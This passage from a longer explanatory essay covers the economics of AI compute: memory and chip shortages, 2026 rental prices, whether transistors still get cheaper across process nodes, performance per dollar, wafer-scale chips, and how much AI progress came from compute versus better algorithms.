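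Using ordinary DRAM in AI chips would avoid the loss, but the chips would be much slower because they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Memory connects to a chip along its edge, which has limited room. By Dylan Patel's figures, one stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same stretch of edge delivers at most 0.13 terabytes a second.

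The memory shortage began with a glut that caused memory makers to lose money in 2023 and stop building factories. By the time prices recovered and construction resumed, it was too late for new factories to make much difference before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, bigger budgets will partly go toward higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the total rises by 50%. If so, their spending on everything other than memory will fall by about 9%. The forecast may be too high, because TrendForce has become more cautious about memory prices since publishing it in August. But it shows that spending can rise by 50% without buying 50% more chips.

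Packaging was the main worry in 2023 and 2024. It became easier to get because it is simpler than making chips and companies besides TSMC can do it. NVIDIA has used the packaging firm Amkor for some of its chips, and Google and Amazon have begun using Intel's packaging. TSMC also has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers can fill.

### Power and money

Dylan Patel thinks the United States can find enough power, because there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the most efficient kind of gas turbine, but data centres can also run on ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Most of these cost more, but power is a small part of the cost of running a chip. Owning and running an H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023, costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. If the price of power doubled, that would rise to about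 $1.50.

His argument deals better with the price of power than with getting permission to use it. Connecting to the grid takes a long time, electricians are scarce, and local opposition can stop a project however much the developer is willing to pay. Bengio and colleagues also list energy among the factors that could slow AI progress before 2030. TrendForce's analysts said in November that limits on power and stricter American policy on data centres could reduce demand for memory in 2028.

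According to Dylan Patel, cloud companies refused for about four months to sign contracts with OpenAI because it didn't have the money. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. Anthropic had the opposite problem, because it had ordered fewer chips than it thought it could use to avoid going bankrupt if sales disappointed. When its revenue took off in early 2026, it had customers and money but not enough chips, and had to look for more at short notice from suppliers it would once have avoided.

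Money can limit one company while chip supply limits the industry. If Anthropic outbids a rival for chips that already exist, it gets more compute and the rival gets less. Only money that pays for new factories increases the total, and those factories take years to build.

### Prices through 2026

Rents for AI chips rose for most of the year. Between January and October, rents rose 160% for NVIDIA's H200, 120% for the B200, and 35% for the older H100, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz quoted by Asianet Newsable. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. In November, NVIDIA told investors that some customers were renewing leases on H100-generation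 chips at twice the original price, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

A company renting B200s at market prices got 55% less computing per dollar in October than in January, which worked against growth. The largest AI companies mostly avoided this because they signed long contracts before rents rose, but they pay the new prices for any computing they add.

In November, contract rents for the B300 and GB300, improved versions of the B200, fell 10%, according to a SemiAnalysis post quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. For many contracts it was the first monthly fall. SpaceX cut its rates for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. But in the last week of November the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

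Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for the large blocks with fast connections that training needs. Musk rents out such large blocks, so he has an interest in saying this. But he was also asking to rent chips himself to run his company's model, Grok, so that more of the company's own supercomputer could work on training.

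Much of the demand for chips comes from companies running models for their customers, so high rental prices are stronger evidence that compute limits sales than that it limits research. But the two uses compete for many of the same chips, and a company that needs more of them for customers has fewer left for training and experiments.

Memory prices followed a similar path. By March a gigabyte of DRAM cost about $12, roughly three times its price before the shortage. TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise another 13% to 18% in the third quarter, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026), and another 10% to 15% in the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* reports that in November the open-market price of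 DDR4, the older type, fell about 7%, while the price of DDR5, the current type, kept rising.

Shares in AI companies began falling before rents did. In October investors worried that AI would not earn enough to repay its debts and that higher interest rates would make data centres harder to finance. The cost of insuring American technology companies' debt against default reached a record in the middle of the month, and ASML's shares fell 5% in a day while it was telling customers it could not make enough machines. Its shares could fall despite the shortage because a share price depends on profits many years ahead. An analyst at the bank Jefferies attributed ASML's lower valuation mainly to doubts about 2028 and 2029. But if those doubts make lenders cautious, chip orders can fall well before then.

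### Why a cheaper chip can cost more to rent

Each generation of chips does more work for every dollar it costs to make, yet in 2026 even old chips became more expensive to rent. Suppose an old chip costs $1.40 an hour to own and run, and a new one costs $2.80 but does three times as much work. The new chip can do an hour of the old chip's work for 93 cents, so nobody would pay more than that to rent an old chip if anyone could buy as many new ones as they liked.

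Now suppose the factories are full and customers will pay $3 for the same amount of work, so the old chip rents for $3 and the new one for $9. The cost of computing has fallen by a third, and the rent on the old chip has more than doubled. The difference goes to whoever owns chips or has the right to buy them.

Better software pushes rents up further. Dylan Patel gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run. An H100 can produce more tokens with the newer model, and customers value each token more, so the chip is worth more than it was three years earlier. As software improves, companies therefore get more from the chips they have, but they also have a reason to bid more for additional chips.

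Dwarkesh Patel extends this reasoning to a hypothetical H100 that could do the work of a human software engineer. He calculates that it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times the market rate in July. He recognises that ten million extra engineers might push salaries down, but thinks economists' work on skilled immigration gives some reason to doubt it.

The worst shortage may not produce the highest profits. NVIDIA and the memory makers have charged what the market will pay. According to Dylan Patel, ASML has raised its prices no faster than its machines have improved, even though it has no competitor. Its machines can therefore be scarce even at a low price, and the low price gives ASML less reason to build more.

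### Will high prices bring more supply?

The usual objection is that shortages end because anyone who can supply more stands to profit. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a set of metals would become more expensive over the next decade. Ehrlich lost, because high prices led people to find more metal and ways to use less of it. Dwarkesh Patel raises this bet as an objection to his own forecast.

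Suppliers are responding by adding capacity. TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Goldman Sachs and UBS expect TSMC to invest $85 billion to $90 billion in 2027, more than double its 2025 investment. Memory makers are expanding too. According to 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly through 2027 and fall in 2028, or as early as the last quarter of 2027 if demand weakens. The shortage could still worsen in the short run. Industry sources cited in Han (2026), *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect the leading makers to cut supply by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters.

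Dwarkesh Patel replies that compute is a poor match for the metals in the bet because its supply responds more slowly to price and buyers have fewer substitutes. He notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. He expects compute to become cheap eventually, but thinks that until then its supply will grow too slowly to keep up with its rising value.

The past few years support both of them. Packaging and power each looked like the limit on AI and then eased, much as Simon would have predicted. But these were the quickest inputs to expand. Chip factories take much longer, and ASML depends on suppliers whose specialised workers are hard to replace or train quickly.

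Older factories are a possible substitute. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked why companies couldn't make AI chips on the 7 nm process, which has plenty of capacity. Dylan Patel answered that the newest chips improve on much more than raw speed. On some models, a rack of Blackwell chips can be about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, largely because of better connections between chips. This partly supports the opposing case, because both generations use much the same manufacturing process, so most of the gain must come from design. Dylan Patel said some of those designs would not work at 7 nm, but he agreed that companies might use the old factories if compute became valuable enough.

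Suppliers also have to believe that the demand will last. Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution is rational, because an idle factory costs almost as much as a busy one. If TSMC builds too little, the cloud companies bear most of the lost sales. Only the threat of losing customers to Samsung or Intel would therefore make it take more risk. But customers are reluctant to switch, because it takes years to get a chip working on another company's process and the result may be worse.

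Most of the factories TSMC is building will open in 2028 and 2029. If AI companies are still growing quickly by then, they will probably be waiting for lithography machines. If their revenue or credit has run out, there will be spare chips, and the price of renting them will fall towards the cost of running them.

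## Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

Building new factories is a slow way to get more compute. For decades the industry could also get it more quickly by moving to new process nodes, each of which made transistors both faster and cheaper. The speed gains largely ended in the mid-2000s. Since about 2012, people in the chip industry have argued over whether transistor costs have stopped falling too.

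### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A chip's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to speed and heat when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage in the same proportion. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it has to move per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. If the dimensions and voltage shrink by 30%, capacitance also falls by 30%, and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast because a smaller transistor switches sooner. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or 0.49 of its old value, and so does the transistor's area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run 43% faster without giving off more heat per square millimetre. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

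It worked only while the supply voltage could keep falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold never switches off completely. In *Moore's Law* (2016), William Holt, then head of manufacturing at Intel, gives the physical limit for ordinary transistors. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases leakage current at least tenfold, so lowering it by 180 millivolts increases leakage at least a thousandfold.

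By the mid-2000s leakage was wasting so much power that engineers nearly stopped lowering the voltage. At a fixed voltage, a transistor shrunk by the same 30% and run at a faster clock speed uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Intel sold a 33 MHz processor in 1990 and a 3.8 GHz one in 2004, the year it cancelled a planned 4 GHz model. The fastest desktop chips today run at about 6 GHz.

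Designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip instead of raising its clock speed. This did little for programs in which each step depends on the last. It helped neural networks more, because most of their arithmetic consists of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. NVIDIA's H100 does many of them at once while running at under 2 GHz.

### Did costs stop falling at 28 nm?

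In *Feature dimension reduction slowdown*, Handel Jones (2012), who runs a market research firm, gave an early warning that costs might stop falling. Jones expected a logic gate (a small group of transistors) to cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm, and possibly more at 14 nm as well. Zvi Or-Bach (2014) declared that Moore's law had already ended at 28 nm. He wrote that engineers could still double the number of transistors on a chip, but not at a lower cost.

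Or-Bach used charts from NVIDIA, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, ASML and Jones's firm, which showed wafer prices rising fast enough to cancel most of the gain in density. He added that much of a chip hardly shrinks. More than 65% of an average chip's area was SRAM, the fast memory beside the logic. From 28 nm to the 16 and 14 nm nodes, SRAM would become only about 1.1 times as dense, while logic could at best become four times as dense. Another 10% or more was input, output and analogue circuits, which shrink poorly. On those figures, the same chip would still take up about 75% of its old area, so moving it to the newer node would save money only if wafer prices rose by less than a third.

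Or-Bach had a commercial interest in his conclusion, because his company, MonolithIC 3D, was developing a way to stack layers of transistors, which his article recommends as the alternative. But Google's Milind Shah, who had no such interest, reached the same conclusion in 2023. Or-Bach quotes him as saying that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Previously, each generation had cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's chart shows the cost of 100 million gates flat or slightly rising since 2012.

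Holt disputed the claim in 2016. He agreed that the cost of processing a given area of wafer was rising faster than before, but said Intel had made up for it by packing transistors more tightly than the historical trend would predict, so the cost per transistor was still falling on schedule at 14 nm. Intel made its own chips and didn't pay another company's margin on the wafers, so its costs could fall while its competitors' did not. It then attempted an even larger increase in density at 10 nm, and that node arrived about three years late.

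Estimates of TSMC's prices also show costs falling after 28 nm. In 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, modelled what TSMC charged at each node. According to 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*, the model uses the same hypothetical chip, with 90.7 billion transistors, for every node.

| Node | Mass production | Price per wafer in 2020 | Price per chip | Price per billion transistors |
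|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | $331 | $3.65 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $5,992 | $274 | $3.02 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 | $2.57 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 | $2.62 |

The price per transistor fell by 30% between 16 nm and 7 nm and then levelled off. The prices for the older nodes are hypothetical, since at 16 nm each of these chips would be far too large for a lithography machine to print in one piece, and a wafer would yield only 12 of them.

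Scotten Jones, whose company sells a competing cost model, thinks CSET's prices are too low for the oldest nodes and too high for 5 nm (*Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, 2020). If so, transistors were still getting cheaper at 5 nm. He also says a new node looks expensive at first because TSMC writes off its equipment over five years. After that, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half, although TSMC keeps part of the saving. A ten-year-old node's equipment has already been written off, which accounts for part of the price gap between it and a new node.

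Two large NVIDIA chips allow a fairer comparison, because both came out a few years after their nodes did. The GM200, released in 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres at 28 nm. A 28 nm wafer then cost about $3,000, according to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, so a billion transistors cost $3.19 if we ignore defects and the wasted edge of the wafer. A Blackwell die is almost ten times as dense and comes from a $17,000 wafer, which works out to $1.85 per billion. The cost therefore fell 42% in about ten years, or by more than half after inflation. If it had still fallen 30% with a new generation every two years, the total drop would have been 83%. If it had halved with each generation, as it did in Flamm's history, the drop would have been 97%. Or-Bach was right that the old trend had broken, but "not at a lower cost" was too strong.

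### From 3 nm to 2 nm

SemiAnalysis declared that Moore's law would end, in economic terms, with the move from 5 nm to 3 nm chips. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, estimated that a 3 nm wafer would cost about 35% more than a 5 nm one and hold at best 56% more transistors. Each transistor would then be about 15% cheaper, which they called the weakest improvement from any major node in over 50 years. For a typical chip that is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, density would rise only 30%, and transistors would not get cheaper at all. The SRAM cell in the main version of the 3 nm process was the same size as at 5 nm.

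Later wafer prices were more favorable. Epoch AI estimates that a 5 nm wafer costs about $17,500 and a 3 nm one about $20,000, only 14% more, so transistors would be about 12% cheaper even on a typical chip. The saving is larger for NVIDIA's Rubin. At the 60% yield assumed earlier for Blackwell and $20,000 per wafer, a billion transistors cost $3.10 on Rubin, compared with $4.26 on Blackwell. Rubin's yield would have to fall below 44% to cancel the saving. Its gain in density is slightly larger than Patel and Ahmad's best case, so some of the gain probably comes from NVIDIA's layout rather than TSMC's process.

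The step to 2 nm looks worse. EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025) reports that a 2 nm wafer costs $30,000 or more, against about $20,000 at 3 nm. It concludes that the cost per transistor will rise for the first time in a major transition, though CSET's model already had a small rise at 5 nm. onvista's *TSMC* (September 2026) still gives the same two prices but doesn't name a source.

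PhoneArena relays a competing report from Taiwan that 3 nm wafers already cost $25,000 to $27,000, which would make the increase only 10% to 20%. TSMC promises a density gain of more than 15% across a whole chip. The table also includes a calculation with a 23% gain, in case the real figure is well above that minimum.

| Price of a 3 nm wafer | Cost per transistor at 2 nm, if 15% denser | If 23% denser |
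|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 30% higher | 22% higher |
| $25,000 | 4% higher | 2% lower |
| $27,000 | 3% lower | 10% lower |

Whether a 2 nm transistor costs more than a 3 nm one depends almost entirely on today's price for a 3 nm wafer. Epoch AI puts that price at $17,000 to $22,000, and even at $22,000 the 2 nm transistor would cost 11% to 19% more. The cost per transistor is therefore more likely to rise than fall, but the evidence consists of estimates and press reports that may share the same few sources.

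The density figure is firmer, though people often wrongly quote the figure for only the densest logic cells. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* estimates that these cells reach 313 million transistors per square millimetre at 2 nm. A whole Blackwell die averages 130 million. On-chip memory is still the weak point, as TSMC's best SRAM at 2 nm stores about 38 megabits per square millimetre, less than 20% more than at 5 nm, two full nodes earlier.

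Ben Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, expects costs to keep rising after 2 nm. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, TSMC's 1.6 nm node, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. A factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at the newest nodes, partly because new transistor designs make much of the old equipment useless. Bajarin sells the full model to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. He is more confident that costs are rising than he is in the exact figures.

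Wafers at existing nodes will also cost more in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reports that TSMC plans to raise prices at advanced nodes by 5% to 10% and charge a premium of 10% to 15% to customers who want more capacity than they first ordered. Prices at older nodes will rise by as much as 10%, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. By October, TSMC was also considering raising packaging prices by up to 20%, though it had not confirmed the increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase as Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin*. In November, Taiwanese chip designers were preparing for wafer prices to rise by 10% to more than 20% across the industry, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

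These price increases come during a shortage, so they partly reflect what customers will pay and are a weaker guide to what a wafer costs to make. They also matter less for AI than for cheap electronics, since a 25% increase would add about $221 to the cost of a B200's two logic dies, or less than 1% of the B200's selling price.

### Why a dollar still buys more computing

Even if transistors have barely become cheaper, AI chips give buyers much more for their money. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips from 2023 to 2025 bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, its researchers divided the total computing power of the chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. They then fitted a steady growth rate to the 12 quarters.

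Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. Hopper and Blackwell use much the same manufacturing process, so the largest jump in the series came without a new node.

A longer comparison shows how much of the improvement came from cheaper transistors and how much from better use of them. After inflation, NVIDIA's 2025 GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is also a gain of 49% a year. The GB300 has 208 billion transistors, 13.6 times the P100's 15.3 billion, so a dollar buys 2.5 times as many transistors, a gain of about 11% a year. Each transistor does nearly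 15 times as much computing. Measured in doublings, cheaper transistors provided a quarter of the improvement in performance per dollar, and better design provided the rest.

That quarter is approximate, because the price of a finished chip also covers memory, packaging and NVIDIA's profit. NVIDIA's profit margin is higher than it was in 2016, so transistors would have become cheaper faster if the margin had stayed the same.

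Most of the gain in design came from specialised circuits. In a conventional processor, fetching and directing an instruction can take 20 or more times as much energy as multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Since 2017 NVIDIA's AI chips have included tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in response to a single instruction, so the chip fetches and directs one instruction for many multiplications. Tensor cores are of little use for software such as word processors, but multiplying blocks of numbers takes up most of a neural network's computing time.

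Designers have also made chips faster by using shorter numbers. The area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so four 8-bit multipliers fit in about the space of one 16-bit multiplier. Epoch AI adjusts for this by counting bit-operations, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. This removes only part of the gain from shorter numbers. The GB300 has as many transistors as its predecessor, the GB200, and the same speed on 8-bit numbers, but it is 50% faster on 4-bit numbers. By Epoch AI's measure, it delivers 32% more performance per dollar, though a developer who trains in 8 bits gets none of that improvement. A developer who can switch from 16 bits to 4 gains more than the series indicates.

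Sellers' margins also affect the result. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB200 when the TPU is priced at what Google pays its suppliers and the GB200 at what customers pay. A B200 sells for about five times what it costs to make, so NVIDIA's markup could account for the whole difference. Price cuts also look like technical progress in the series. The H100 did not change between early 2023 and late 2025, but its performance per dollar rose 25% because NVIDIA lowered its price and the dollar lost value.

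Epoch AI's longer series shows slower growth in performance per dollar. Across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, it doubled about every two and a half years, or grew 33% a year. For the 26 processors that AI researchers typically used, it grew 40% a year. That series counted only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and left out tensor cores and lower-precision number formats, the improvements that mattered most for AI. This explains at least part of the gap between these rates and 49%, so the two series don't show that hardware progress has sped up.

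### A whole wafer as one chip

Moving data between chips takes far more time and energy than moving it within one, so engineers have long wanted to leave the wafer uncut. Gene Amdahl, who had helped design IBM's mainframes, founded Trilogy Systems in 1980 to build a mainframe from wafer-sized chips and raised about $230 million.

Defects were one of Trilogy's main problems. A mainframe processor consists of thousands of different circuits, each with its own function, so a spare of one kind can't replace a broken one of another. Trilogy therefore built each circuit three times and took a majority vote of the outputs, so that one copy could fail harmlessly. But this design needed three times as much silicon and gave off far more heat. Trilogy could not get the wafers to work reliably and abandoned the plan in 1984.

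Cerebras succeeded with the same basic idea 35 years later because its processor consists of hundreds of thousands of identical small cores. When a core is faulty, the network between the cores routes data around it to a spare. The first version, as SIGARCH described it in 2019, had 400,000 cores and 1.2 trillion transistors on 460 square centimetres of silicon. The third version, from 2024, has about 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras uses 900,000.

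Such a chip has a little over 30 defects at 0.07 defects per square centimetre, the rate implied by a 60% yield on Blackwell. If every part had to work, only about one wafer in 300 would be usable, by the yield formula given earlier. But each core is only about 0.05 square millimetres, so 30 defects disable less than 2 square millimetres. On an ordinary large chip, one defect can ruin 800 square millimetres, although NVIDIA also switches off faulty sections and sells the rest.

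This lowers the cost of silicon area but not the cost per transistor. At $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, a square millimetre of usable silicon costs Cerebras about 38 cents, compared with 55 cents for Blackwell. But Blackwell's transistors are packed more tightly. The third Cerebras chip has 4 trillion transistors, at about $4.40 per billion, slightly more than Blackwell's $4.26. The wafer is also a tiny part of the cost of the full system, which needs its own power supply and cooling. In 2023 Cerebras put the cost of a supercomputer with 64 of its wafers at about $100 million, or $1.6 million per wafer.

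Cerebras's buyers pay for speed, which comes from keeping data in SRAM on the wafer. The company therefore depends on SRAM, the part of a chip that has nearly stopped shrinking. Its first chip had 18 gigabytes of SRAM at 16 nm, the second had 40 at 7 nm, and the third had only 44 at 5 nm, even though the transistor count grew by more than half between the second and the third.

### How much is left to gain

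In a December 2025 essay, "Why AGI Will Not Happen", Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argued that hardware gains of this kind are nearly used up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the full range of human abilities.) He thinks graphics processors reached their best performance for their cost around 2018. Since then, he argues, designers have relied on one-time improvements, such as tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits. Better connections between the chips in a rack still help, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

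The physical limit in his argument is the movement of data. Fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes over a thousand times as much energy as multiplying it, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Between Google's second and seventh generations of TPU, peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose 50-fold, but the rate at which memory delivers data rose only about 12-fold. Chipmakers have described a similar slowdown in the manufacturing process. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in density, power and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl".

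Dan Fu, who leads low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software and training with 4-bit numbers could recover much of the rest. He also points out that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the largest new clusters. The two men later debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

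Fu is right that there is waste, but the gain from eliminating it is limited. Going from 20% to 100% of peak speed would multiply useful training compute by five, about four years' growth at Epoch AI's rate, and nobody gets close to 100%. The waste is also closely tied to Dettmers's bottleneck, since chips often sit idle waiting for data. Meta reported using about 40% of peak speed for Llama 3 in 2024, twice the figure Fu gives for newer models. The newer models save compute by activating only some of their parameters for each token, but they spend more time moving data between chips, so part of the apparent waste results from that design.

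Dettmers's date of 2018 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures unless one-off improvements are excluded. Those improvements matter to anyone buying chips, but they are a poor basis for a forecast. Rubin offers an early test because it is 3.3 times as fast as the GB300 on 4-bit numbers. If it costs less than 2.2 times as much, its gain in speed per dollar will at least match a year of growth at 49%. But Dettmers expects gains like faster 4-bit circuits to run out, so a better test would hold the length of the numbers fixed and measure how much training a dollar buys on real models. If that figure stalled for two generations in a row, he would be right about the hardware. If developers got from 20% of peak speed back to 40%, they would double the training they get per dollar, but Epoch AI's series would not show it because it uses peak speeds.

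The narrower question of whether transistors are still getting cheaper takes less data to answer. Once large AI chips made at 2 nm are on sale, anyone can count their transistors and measure their dies. The yield and the price TSMC charged for the wafer will be harder to get, because its customers have good reasons to keep both secret.

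## How much of AI's progress came from more compute

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, but researchers have also changed how models learn. To separate the two effects, they estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. If the old method would need four times as much, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of four.

Researchers can compare better methods with better hardware by measuring how many times less compute a method needs to reach the same score. This gives a single answer only if the factor is the same at every score. A method might reduce the compute needed by three quarters at an easy score and by 99% at a hard one, which is a gain of 4 at the first and 100 at the second. Much of the disagreement over how fast AI software improves comes from this variation.

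### Chess, logic puzzles and photographs

The earliest comparisons come from other parts of computing. In 2013, Katja Grace estimated how many rating points chess and Go programs gained from a doubling of hardware speed, then attributed the rest of their improvement to software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) recounts that software contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware across several fields. Grace considered these figures optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice and measure a field that is improving quickly.

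In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested old and new software on old and new computers, using programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Ho and colleagues report that programs from 2019 running on 1999-era hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Over those two decades, better software had therefore helped about as much as better hardware.

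Hernandez and Brown trained image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2019 and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it used half as many operations per pass through the pictures and needed 22 times fewer passes. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. Better methods also raised the accuracy possible with a fixed amount of compute. According to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), AlexNet's first guess was right for 56.5% of pictures, while a 2019 network using about as many operations per picture got 79.1% right.

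The figure of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training stops. The model had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and stopping there would have cut the gain to 30. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy but every 20 days for 88%.

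Better methods contributed less than bigger training runs. Compute in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown estimated that better methods multiplied this by another 25, for an effective increase of 7.5 million-fold. Methods therefore accounted for about a fifth of the doublings in effective compute.

### The 22,000-fold gain

Retraining old language models at the size of new ones would be very expensive, so Ho and colleagues used statistics instead in the 2024 study described earlier. They took the Chinchilla formula, assumed that each parameter and each token became more useful by a fixed percentage every year, and found the percentages that best fitted the models in their data. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about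 22,000 times.

Training compute rose about a millionfold over those years, or 20 doublings. Better software added another 14, so compute supplied 58% of the total.

But nobody had seen a 22,000-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues pointed out that their data contained not even a 10,000-fold one. They also warned that some improvements might do little for small models. When they tried versions of their formula in which the benefit of scale changed over time, these fitted the data almost as well.

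### Taking the improvements back out

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from, counting it from 2012 instead of 2014. They trained a small language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

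| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Transforms the output of the model's units | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule | Makes the adjustments smaller as training goes on | Less than 1.05 |

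Multiplying these gains overstates what the components achieve together. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back at once, they measured a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. When they compared the modern model with an LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before 2017, they measured a factor of 7.9, while multiplying gives 21.7. They compare swapping in a single older component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run even worse than a Model T because nothing else in it suits the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine matters.

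In small models, all these changes together produced a gain of less than a factor of 10. Improvements the team did not test, such as better data, contribute almost another factor of 10, according to published estimates. That brings the total to a factor of 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar test on a model about 45 times larger, where three improvements gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. The larger gains in the paper's survey, 10 to 50 times or more, came from changes whose benefits appeared only with a lot of compute, mainly the Transformer.

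### Why the gain grows with compute

An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, can compare tokens with one another directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 20 or 30 million parameters.

The Transformer's compute saving over the LSTM grows with scale. To reach an avoidable error of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. An ordinary improvement would save the same proportion of compute at every scale, so on a graph of error against compute with logarithmic axes, its line would run parallel to the LSTM's. The Transformer's line is steeper, so the gap widens as compute increases. For a lab that never trains a larger model, the saving does not grow over time.

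The lines also show roughly what compute and method each contributed. The table extends the lines for the LSTM and a 2017-style Transformer to 10²² operations, close to the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023.

| Avoidable error | With 10¹⁶ operations | With 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.82 | 0.83 |

Measured by avoidable error, most of the improvement came from compute. Giving the LSTM a million times more compute cuts its avoidable error by 60%, while switching to a Transformer without adding compute cuts it by 16%. Doing both cuts it by 75%.

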